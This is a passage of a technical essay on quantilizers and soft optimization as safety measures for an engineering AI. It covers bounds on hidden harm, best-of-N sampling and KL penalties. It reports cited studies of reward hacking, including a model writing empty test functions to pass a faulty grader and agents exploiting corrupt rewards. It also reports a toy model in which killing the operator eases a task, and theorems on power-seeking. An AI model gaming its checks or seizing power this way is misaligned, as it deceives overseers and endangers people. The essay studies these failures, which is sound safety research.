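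Suppose a design drawn from γ causes a catastrophe with probability ε. The guarantee then limits the quantilizer's probability of causing one to at most ε/q, and this limit is itself at least εs/p. The limit is below 1 only if ε is smaller than p/s. So catastrophes have to be rarer under γ than successes, and a thousand times rarer to keep the guaranteed risk near one in a thousand. For the strawberry task with p at one in a million, γ would have to produce a catastrophe less than about once in a billion draws, which nobody could verify by testing the designs one at a time.

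The bound describes the worst case, and the actual harm may be much lower. When q = p and the score picks out the successful designs perfectly, a quantilizer is equivalent to drawing from γ repeatedly until a design works. Its expected harm reaches the bound only if the successful designs account for all of γ's hidden harm. If the harm comes mainly from clumsy designs that fail, selecting for success makes the system safer. The strawberry task looks closer to the worst case, because a technology that can copy tissue cell by cell can probably do many other things, and the crude designs that fail are mostly harmless.

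### Setting the fraction q

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, give a simple rule. Let k be the average error of the score under γ, which here is the average hidden cost, and let r be the largest expected cost that the designers will tolerate. The quantilizer's cost is at most k/q, so they should set

q = k/r.

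In the example with 1,000 designs, k is 1. If the designers will tolerate an expected cost of 50, they should keep the top 2%, or 20 designs.

This rule sets a floor for q, since anything smaller might exceed the tolerated risk, and the difficulty of the task sets a ceiling of p/s. The designers need both:

k/r ≤ q ≤ p/s.

If k = 1 and r = 50, then q must be at least 0.02. If only one design in 200 works and the designers want an even chance of success, q must be at most 0.01. No value of q is then both safe enough and effective enough, so the designers have to find a better γ, accept more risk or give up on the task. This calculation would be useful even when it rules out every q, because a threshold on the score doesn't show when a task can't be done at an acceptable risk.

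The inputs this method needs are hard to find. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate its expected error, and how to choose the acceptable risk. They also warn that raising the risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

The earlier example of three outputs, in which the rare third one (2%) had the best proxy score and the worst true quality, shows how this could happen. A quantilizer that uses the outputs' ordinary frequencies as γ gets the following results:

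| Fraction q | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild selection is a clear improvement because it removes the mediocre second output and leaves the third rare. As q drops below 0.51, the true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Designers who watch only the score will see steady progress until q reaches 0.02, where the quantilizer has become a maximizer.

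Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, tries to take the choice of q out of the designers' hands by deriving it from measurements of the proxy's error. The system doesn't have a single score for each plan but a probability distribution φ over the plan's possible true values. Designers test φ on plans drawn from γ whose true values they know. From the results they get a bound B on the average loss, which is small when φ considered the true values likely:

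E_γ[−log φ(true value)] ≤ B.

Machine learning researchers can obtain such bounds, for instance by testing on held-out data. Gillen adds a constant C to the loss so that it is never negative, then treats the sum like any other hidden cost. If the system picks at random from the best fraction q of plans, its average loss plus C is at most (B + C)/q. The system chooses the distribution over plans that has the best worst-case result across all sets of true values that fit this limit. The more reliable the proxy is, the harder the system selects.

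The best strategy is often, but not always, a quantilizer. Taylor showed that it is always a quantilizer when the designers know only the average distance between the proxy and the true value. With Gillen's measure of error, the best strategy sometimes also drops the options at the very top, because their estimates are too noisy. This noise is the further reason missing from the suggestion to draw from the 85th to the 95th percentile.

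In practice the bounds may be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error of a program for reading handwritten digits at no more than about 16%, though its actual error is about 1.8%. The essay's toy examples therefore assume a bound more than ten times larger than the real loss. A loose bound is safe, but it makes the system milder than it needs to be. On a hard task, the system can be only slightly milder than necessary and still succeed.

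This method has a more basic problem for a human-blind engineering AI. The AI can test the part of its score that instruments measure, such as how well the cells match, but no instrument measures the hidden harm. Gillen proposes having people rate the outcomes of good and bad attempts at a task. Those ratings would teach the system something about human judgment, but without them B gives no information about side effects.

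A reader of Gillen's essay worried that people would always want to let the system optimize a little harder, because each small step would do little damage and they would notice the dangerous point only after passing it. Gillen agreed but thought a value of q derived from theory would be less tempting to change than one set by hand. That might help a careful team, but a company whose competitor has just chosen a smaller q would still be under pressure to do the same.

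### How the type of error matters

Another reader observed that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case. The designers therefore have to decide which worst case they actually face. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* has a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose the designers know that the score's error satisfies

(E_γ[|error|^m])^(1/m) ≤ ε

for some number m of at least 1, and they know nothing else about the error. The best strategy is then to multiply the probability of each option under γ by (U(x) − b)^(m−1), where b is a cutoff, and to drop everything below the cutoff.

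With m = 1, the designers know only the average error. The exponent is 0, so every option above the cutoff keeps its relative probability, and the system is a quantilizer. With m = 2, they know the average squared error. If one option exceeds the cutoff by three times as much as another, the system multiplies its probability by a factor three times as large, so it optimizes harder than a quantilizer. As m goes to infinity, the system becomes a maximizer over the options that γ allows.

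Larger values of m rule out large errors on rare options. If an option has a probability of one in a million under γ and the average error is at most ε, the error on that option could be as large as 1,000,000ε. If the root-mean-square error is at most ε, the error on that option could be at most 1,000ε, and as m grows, the largest possible error approaches ε. A quantilizer is so cautious because it allows for one rare option being extraordinarily bad. This assumption seems right for an AI that invents new technology, but it would be needlessly strict in a narrower job where engineers can cap the worst error on every option.

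### When imitation or maximization is better

All of this supposes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey analyzes what happens when it can leave out benefits too. The true value of an option is U + I, where U is the proxy score and I is everything the score omits, good or bad. The designers know that I is not too negative on average under γ, so E_γ[I] ≥ −k. Carey then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed result, and the answer depends on how large the omitted harms and benefits can be:

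| What the score may omit | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits up to b | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harms up to b, benefits of any size | Maximizing or drawing from γ, whichever guarantees more | max U − b, or E_γ[U] − k |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Drawing from γ | E_γ[U] − k |

Carey calls drawing from γ "imitation", because γ in the paper comes from human demonstrations.

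The first row is the usual case for quantilizers when b is 0. Even then, the best fraction may be q = 1. The guarantee is E_Q[U] − k/q, and lowering q from 1 to 0.1 increases k/q by 9k, so it is worthwhile only if the expected score rises by more than 9k. If the designs in γ all score about the same, the designers should just draw one from γ. If k is positive and the scores have an upper limit, the guarantee falls without limit as q approaches 0.

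In the second row, each option can do only limited damage, so a maximizer loses at most b to omitted harm. A quantilizer can lose just as much, because the harms may all fall on the options it favors while large benefits elsewhere keep γ's average acceptable. It also gets a lower score, so it has no advantage. The assumption of limited damage might hold for a small experiment in a sealed laboratory, where the worst accident destroys the building, but it doesn't hold for a system that could build self-replicating machinery.

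The third row is the most troubling. Suppose half of the designs in γ have an omitted benefit of 1,000 and the other half have an omitted harm of 1,000. The average is 0, so γ looks safe. But if the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful designs and loses 1,000 every time. The assumptions put no limit on the size of this loss. Any strategy other than drawing from γ can do arbitrarily badly, because it gives up some of the benefits that offset the harms.

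Designers could avoid this by counting only the harms, so that the cost is never negative and the original guarantee applies. They would then have to show that γ's total harm is small without subtracting any benefits. MIRI's summary lists this among the method's limits, since quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. An ordinary laboratory procedure probably has modest benefits and harms, but a major new technology could easily have enormous ones, so the first row becomes harder to justify as the designs in γ become more ambitious.

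### A random satisficer is a quantilizer

The system in Everitt and colleagues' paper is a satisficer that picks at random. It moves among states that each display a reward between 0 and 1, but some states are corrupt and display a false reward. The system visits every state, lists those whose displayed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them uniformly at random, and stays there.

Everitt and colleagues assume that for any reward threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states pass it. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states pass this threshold, and even if every corrupt state is among them, only about 3% of the passing states are corrupt. Choosing at random from the passing states therefore gives an expected true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is 0.06 below the maximum.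 Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose almost all of the achievable true reward.

The paper also reports a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and got a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing system averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, it averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 but just 0.05 at the theory's recommended threshold of 0.8. The theory's guarantee did not apply with one goal tile because good tiles were much rarer than the theory assumes.

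The connection with satisficing holds in general. Suppose a satisficer draws options from some distribution γ and accepts the first one whose expected score reaches the threshold u₀. Let q be the share of γ that passes. The probability that it ends up with a given acceptable option x is then

P(x) = γ(x)/q,

which is the formula for a quantilizer. The only difference is which number the designers choose. If they set the threshold, the options in γ determine q, and if they set q, the options determine the threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 might keep half of γ on an easy task and a millionth of it on a hard one. The designers would see the same threshold in both cases, although the limit on hidden costs has gone from twice γ's average to a million times.

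A satisficer that searches in a fixed order has no such limit, because it always ends up with the same option. One that searches at random has a base distribution whether or not anyone chose it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the base distribution matters a great deal. One action leads to a good state with a displayed reward slightly below 1, and many other actions lead to a single corrupt state that displays exactly 1. A system that picks at random between the two states reaches the good one half the time. If 99 actions lead to the corrupt state, a system that picks at random among the actions reaches the good state only once in a hundred tries. The guarantee still holds in the second case, but it is useless because the base distribution was already bad.

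The same problem arises with whole plans. If there are a thousand ways to fool the microscope and ten ways to grow a matching strawberry, choosing uniformly among plans that pass the test will nearly always pick one that fools the microscope. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly worried that a clever system might fill up the top fraction with thousands of variants of one dangerous plan, much as children who earn points for trying new foods argue that a trivial change makes an old food new. The reply was that the system draws from a distribution learned from people or some other trusted source, so the variants count only as much as that source makes them likely. An engineering AI that assembles its own list of plans lacks this protection.

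## Why the base distribution usually comes from human behavior

The usual suggestion is to base γ on human behavior. Designers record how people do a task, train a model to predict what they would do, and let the quantilizer choose among the model's predictions.

Human behavior makes an attractive base distribution because people have already tried many ways of doing most jobs, and the results have been tolerable without anyone having to list the possible harms first. For example, a technician who needs water for a tissue culture doesn't drain the town's reservoir, even though no laboratory manual forbids it, so plans sampled from a record of technicians' work would almost never include doing that. Carey turns this idea into a condition on the teacher, who must show in the demonstrations anything the instructions leave out.

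Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Imitating people could still cause harm short of extinction. People sometimes start fires, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could start them a hundred times as often. The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the demonstrations. Carey proves that if the system has any chance of taking an action with zero probability under γ, its expected loss has no upper bound.

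### Demonstrations in three simple games

In 2019 Carey tested the method on three games, each with a proxy score that a maximizer could exploit:

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Distance covered and time survived | Leaned forward and fell over |
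| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. For comparison, Carey also trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy score.

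The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while larger fractions made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper even though the theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because only in that game was harm the one thing the proxy score could leave out.

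One likely reason is that these systems only approximate a quantilizer. A true quantilizer draws actions from γ itself, whereas these networks learned from a sample of γ and could produce actions no player had taken. At q = 0.01 the sample is also tiny, about 38 demonstrations for Hopper and four for Video Pinball.

### Picking the best of several answers

A language model trained on human writing can supply far more human-like options than a few thousand recorded games. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt that quantilizing makes such models much more useful for alignment. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from a generative model. The reader thought quantilizers were safer than those systems, as long as the training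 data is safe and the task doesn't require much selection.

The closest method in common use is best-of-N sampling. Developers draw N answers from a model, score them with a reward model (a second network that estimates how good an answer is), and keep the one with the highest score. This gives the same cap on hidden costs as quantilizing with q = 1/N, but it distributes probability differently below the cap. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. In the analysis by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by

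N · u^(N−1).

With N = 100, best-of-N multiplies the probability of the very best answers by nearly 100, of answers at the 99th percentile by 37, and of answers at the 95th by 0.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1% by exactly 100 and gives the rest zero probability. Best-of-N never gives an answer in the top 1% more probability than the quantilizer does, and about 37% of the time it picks an answer from below the top 1%. Within the top 1%, however, it favors the highest scores, where a flawed score is often least reliable.

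Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured what this does to accuracy. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. They also tried a penalty for unusual answers. To build it, they trained a network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and they used the network's prediction error as a sign that an answer was atypical. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

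| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The network that computes the penalty was trained only on GSM8K problems. On the two unfamiliar sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward model.

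These declines are consistent with the quantilizer's guarantee. If a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, the guarantee for N = 5 only caps the error rate of the selected answers at 100%. The cap is useful against rare disasters but barely limits common mistakes.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, their algorithm HedgeTune can find the single best N from a sample of answers with known proxy and true scores. They also studied a softer version of best-of-N, which picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). In one experiment, the proxy score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 draws, soft selection at the best λ already gave roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the answer with the highest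 proxy score. The designers of an engineering AI would have trouble using HedgeTune because they would need true scores that include hidden harm.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical point, and designed a selection rule that avoids this. They measure the reward model's error by its average square, the m = 2 case discussed earlier. On GSM8K, their rule did not lose accuracy as N grew. Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones.

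### Staying near a base model

Developers can also train a model to score well, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. As noted above, this penalty limits only an average, so it doesn't cap how much likelier a single answer can become. It can still work well in practice. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write, so the model could get full marks by writing one that tested nothing.

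Before this training, the model solved 38.0% of the problems and never cheated in this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 45.4%, but it then cheated in 49.8% of its answers. Adding a KL penalty eliminated the cheating but also most of the improvement, leaving accuracy at 40.7%. Training the model under one system prompt and penalizing changes only in its behavior under its default prompt worked better, with 44.2% accuracy and cheating in 0.2% of answers. This fits the reasoning behind quantilizers, since the original model almost never produced the exploit.

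Some developers have dropped the KL penalty because it lowers performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo were trained without it on tasks with rule-based scoring, but warns that dropping it is risky when the score comes from a learned model. The paper proposes steering training away from sharp peaks in the score, where a small change in an answer changes its score a lot. This method did better than the KL penalty in the paper's tests and can replace it entirely. Training still starts from the base model, but nothing then keeps the result close to it, so the method has no bound like a quantilizer's.

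Staying near a base model has a deeper problem, which is that the base model is only a prediction of the people whom the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how an optimizer could exploit the difference. Their argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable theory of how the demonstrators behave and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. It goes roughly as follows:

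1. For each theory, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and after that predicts whatever behavior earns a nearly maximal score.
2. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original theory.
3. Until the event happens, both theories predict the data equally well, so more data doesn't change this ratio.
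4. After the event, an optimizer can follow the variant at a total KL cost of about Δ bits, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.

The same leftover probability would matter for a quantilizer, although Cohen and colleagues don't work out that case. If a switch added only 20 bits, which is probably too few for a real one, it would keep a weight of about one in a million, roughly the q that the strawberry task required. A quantilizer with that q might follow the switch every time. Its guarantee would still hold, but only relative to the learned distribution, which would no longer describe human behavior well.

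Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, after which the base model gave further silence a high probability.

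The 10-nat agent partly succeeded with the same strategy. A 10-nat budget roughly corresponds to behavior that occurs once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

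One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory of the demonstrators' behavior that remains plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, an action that the demonstrators would never take gets a probability of zero. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. It would also need people available to help, though less and less often over time.

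### A prediction of people is a human model

*Thoughts on Human Models* defines human models broadly enough to include systems that imitate human behavior, even if nobody built them to capture human preferences. A human-blind engineering AI therefore can't contain any of the distributions above. A model that predicts technicians well has to represent which checks they skip and which explanations satisfy their supervisors, and the same knowledge would help a system produce designs that merely look good. If the designers used such a model as the base distribution, they would lose the independent audit that was their main reason for excluding human models.

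An accurate predictor of people might not be a useful base distribution. In an online discussion, one commenter raised the possibility that machine learning may become so good at predicting people that it assigns nearly all the probability to one action, X. If X has a probability of 0.9999, all other actions together have 0.0001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most 0.01. It does X at least 99% of the time, so it is little more than an imitator. A poor predictor gives the quantilizer more variety to choose from, but that variety comes from the learning algorithm and not from the person. People could deliberately choose at random to help the quantilizer, but the commenter didn't see how they would do it.

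The reply was that people often leave a good plan untried because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore vary the starting conditions and predict the person's choice in each case, for example by changing the order of the options, making the room slightly warmer or colder, or supposing that the person had just thought of a random word. The reply acknowledged that each of these can go wrong, since warming the room is a bad way to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket, but predicted that something along these lines would work in most cases.

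This is a reasonable answer for a system that is allowed to model people, but it makes the conflict worse for one that isn't, because the predictor now has to represent how a person's choices depend on temperature and passing thoughts.

### Three ways around the conflict

Designers could try to use options that come from people without putting a model of people inside the engineering AI. The judgments below about leakage and auditing are inferences unless a source is named.

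Designers could build the base distribution from a fixed list of, say, 10,000 tissue-growing procedures that laboratories have run, giving each the same probability. The AI would simulate the procedures, rank them by how well the cells match, and pick one at random from the top fraction. It would never have to predict what a person would do. Anything not on the list has zero probability, which avoids the leftover probability that Cohen and colleagues worry about.

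A little information about people still gets in. The procedures include waist-high benches and overnight pauses, from which a capable system could infer something about human bodies and working hours. The audit advantage mostly remains, because a score based on cell matching has no particular tendency to favor procedures that appeal to reviewers. The advantage would be weaker if the list contained proposals that people wrote to win funding. Such proposals would also lack a safety record if nobody had carried them out.

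The list's main weakness is its small size. At q = 0.01 the AI would choose among 100 existing procedures. It could find an unusually good one that most laboratories had overlooked, but it couldn't invent a new one.

A second system that does model people could propose the options, leaving the engineering AI only to score them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in simulated robots, which had to move objects without hitting obstacles or simulated human hands. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for progress and safety. To test the effect of an imperfect scorer, the researchers either added noise to the simulator's predicted positions or made the simulator's robot arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

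Across 60 tasks and all three errors, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the average rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced the average share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator and N = 75, 49.8% of attempts were completed safely and 4.5% had a violation. Some tasks became more dangerous with more proposals. When the robot had to put down a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% of attempts at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

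Khattar and colleagues then allowed the system to choose only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. On the same set of saved decisions, with noisy positions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. The filter can't catch these because it relies on the simulator's own predictions. When the arm's responses were wrong, soft selection at its best setting raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points. So a scorer that models only physics can still be wrong about some options, and more proposals give it more chances to pick one of them.

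The scorer can stay largely free of human models if nobody trains it on the proposals. The complete system still contains a human model, however, because the proposer has one, and the proposer generates the designs that reach the reviewers. If it produces a misleading design with probability ε, a quantilizer passes one on with probability at most ε/q. The audit advantage therefore weakens as q shrinks, but it doesn't vanish. It probably would if developers also trained the proposer on the reviewers' verdicts, because ε would then rise with every round of training.

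The AI could learn its base distribution from patents, technical drawings and laboratory protocols, excluding all letters, photographs and conversations. Unlike a fixed list, this distribution could include new designs. But a model of what engineers tend to design predicts human behavior, so on a strict reading it is a narrow human model.

It would also contain more about people than the file types suggest. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever made them. Engineering files carry much more. One can infer the size of hands from handles, what people forget from warning labels, and how much they fear different accidents from safety margins. Patents contain arguments written to persuade an examiner.

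Training on archives weakens the audit advantage most, because archives consist largely of approved designs. A model that learns to produce typical archived designs also learns what gets past reviewers. Including rejected designs without marking them as rejected would reduce this problem, but most rejected designs probably never reach an archive. Archives also omit much of what makes human behavior safe, since they include plans for weapons and plants that people thought too dangerous to build, but seldom the decision not to build them. Average harm under an archive-trained γ could therefore be much higher than the average harm of what engineers actually do.

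### Human data and the strawberry task

All three methods have trouble with the strawberry task, because nobody has copied a strawberry cell by cell. In a list of procedures that people have run, the share p that succeeds is zero. A quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, so it fails at every q.

A predictive model would give a working procedure some small probability, but it would be extrapolating far beyond its data. Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound that shows how costly this can be. Let C be the average factor by which good answers have to become likelier than they are under the base model, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary answers. In the worst case, every selection method falls short of the good answers by at least

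¼ · √C · ε.

If one procedure in a million works, selecting only working procedures requires C = 1/p, or a million, and the shortfall is 250ε. An error of ε = 0.001 could then lower the score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation doesn't help, because the bound applies no matter how many options the system draws.

Designers could raise p by choosing much larger options. If the earlier guess of a thousand people working for a hundred years is right, a plan on that scale might have a fair chance of success. But a model of human behavior could produce such a plan only by predicting a research community for a century, including its discoveries and disagreements, and a system that can do that is very far from human-blind. People's record of tolerable harm also comes from technologies they have already used, so it is weak evidence about the first machine that can assemble living tissue.

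One commenter considers quantilizing safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but expects harder selection to produce an unaligned intelligence that happens to act through human-like behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect their cautious imitator to support decently superhuman performance, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve. Human data is therefore best suited to jobs that people sometimes already do well, such as growing a clean tissue culture.

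## Base distributions defined without reference to people

If the designers can't use human behavior, they have to define γ some other way. People have suggested treating every option alike, favoring options with short descriptions, favoring options with little impact, and using whatever would happen if the system did nothing. For any of these to work, the system must be able to compute it without a human model, and options drawn from it must do little hidden harm on average. A reasonable share p of those options must also succeed, because a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q.

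### Random actions

The most obvious impartial choice is a uniform distribution over actions. Suppose a laboratory robot has ten possible commands at each step, and growing the tissue requires a particular sequence of 20 commands. A random sequence works with probability 10⁻²⁰. To succeed half the time, the system needs a q of at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so it would have to score about 5 × 10¹⁹ sequences for each one it carries out.

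A base distribution γ of random motor commands requires no human model and does little harm on average, since most such commands just leave a robot twitching on the floor. But q is so small that even very rare disasters matter. The quantilizer causes a disaster that requires 25 particular commands with probability at most 5 in a million, but the guarantee places no limit on the probability of one that requires only 15. This gap matters because an accident such as knocking over a bottle of acid probably takes fewer correct commands than a task such as growing a strawberry.

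Harm can also become more likely because it makes the rest of the task easier. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes a toy model in which an AI has to place N Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step the AI places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰ it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Kwa then considers only the runs that complete the row. A quantilizer samples from these runs when q equals the share of runs that succeed.

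If wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, the button hardly helps, and the operator is fairly safe until N reaches about 10²⁰. But suppose the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. Killing the operator then makes wobbly bricks usable, which doubles the number of ways to place each later brick. At 65 bricks the operator's death is more likely than not, and at 75 its probability is above 99%. To keep the operator safe through 1,000 bricks, the designers would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

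The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but only about one random run in 10⁴² completes a row of 75 bricks with a clumsy operator, so q has to be that small, which makes the limit on harm meaningless. Kwa calls the assumptions unrealistic and notes that the model leaves out oversight, but expects real actions that increase an AI's power to have a similar effect. For example, an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers has many more ways to proceed while the copies run.

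### Random outcomes

The designers could make γ uniform over outcomes instead of actions, so that the system picks an outcome and then works out how to bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare picking a random action to turning a steering wheel at random, and picking a random outcome to driving to a random destination. They also prove a theorem about quantilizers that use this kind of base distribution.

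The theorem concerns a finite set C of options, each of which leads to outcomes with known probabilities. The quantilizer ranks these options by expected utility, and its base distribution γ is uniform over C. Let A and B be groups of options in C. B contains n copies of A if n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs each turn A into a part of B while leaving the other copies and C as a whole unchanged.

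The utilities in any utility function can be reassigned to the outcomes in different orders. Of all the possible reassignments, some make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A, and others do the opposite. The theorem implies that the first group is at least n times as large as the second.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple, so surviving contains two copies of dying. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3:

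| Where death ranks | Number of assignments | Chance of dying | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Survival is more likely than death under four assignments and less likely under two. If surviving led to 500 outcomes instead of two, survival would be at least as likely as death under at least 500 of every 501 assignments. Turner and Tadepalli regard staying alive as a simple case of seeking power, because it keeps more options open.

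The theorem also holds for maximizers, satisficers, systems that take the best of several random draws, and even systems that minimize utility. Optimizing less hard therefore doesn't remove the tendency. Turner has argued elsewhere that AI systems based on expected utility are hard to align because they are so easy to redirect toward other goals, not because they maximize too hard.

It matters a lot whether γ is a distribution over actions or over outcomes. If a player has five buttons and only one avoids immediate death, a uniform choice among buttons kills the player four times in five. A uniform choice among final outcomes usually keeps the player alive, because nearly all of them can be reached only by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli find the tendency less worrying when it concerns only actions, but they add that such systems are less useful.

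Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this style of argument, mainly as it appears in an earlier paper by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents. One objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so its behavior under rearranged values tells us little about what it will do. Another is that having more options falls far short of disempowering humanity. For example, an agent could want to be in the best possible position to save the whales. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and sees something importantly right in the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney expects this idea to predict the behavior of AI systems better if they have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

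Thorstad's first objection is a good one, but a uniform γ is a problem even without rearranging anyone's values. The strawberry score gives 1 to every outcome with a matching copy on the plate. With q = p, the quantilizer picks uniformly among these outcomes. If the system has stopped in only one of every 1,000 of them and is still running machinery somewhere in the rest, it will keep machinery running 99.9% of the time.

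A third objection from Thorstad also applies to this calculation. Thorstad replaces the single outcome "shut down" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Thorstad concludes that either designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will treat its states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behavior.

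For a quantilizer with an explicit γ, the trick would work. The designers could have the system display one of a million numbers before it stops and count each number as a separate outcome. It would then nearly always stop. But its safety would come from how the designers divided up the outcomes, and they would have to specify that correctly too. A purely physical division looks especially bad. Nearly all arrangements of molecules are disordered, so if γ is uniform over them, a typical outcome with two matching strawberries on the plate has everything else destroyed.

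### When harmful states are rare

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reaches a more encouraging result for a system that also chooses uniformly among states. The earlier figure of 0.94, for a world where 0.1% of states are corrupt, comes from a general formula. Let κ be the largest share of states that can be corrupt. By assumption, at least a share 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold δ, so at most κ/(1 − δ) of the passing states are corrupt. In the worst case these are worth nothing and the rest are worth exactly δ, which gives an expected true reward of at least

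δ(1 − κ/(1 − δ)).

This lower bound on expected reward is largest at δ = 1 − √κ, where it equals (1 − √κ)². If 1% of states are corrupt, the system's expected reward is at least 0.81 out of 1. The bound falls to about 0.47 when 10% are corrupt and to 0.25 when 25% are.

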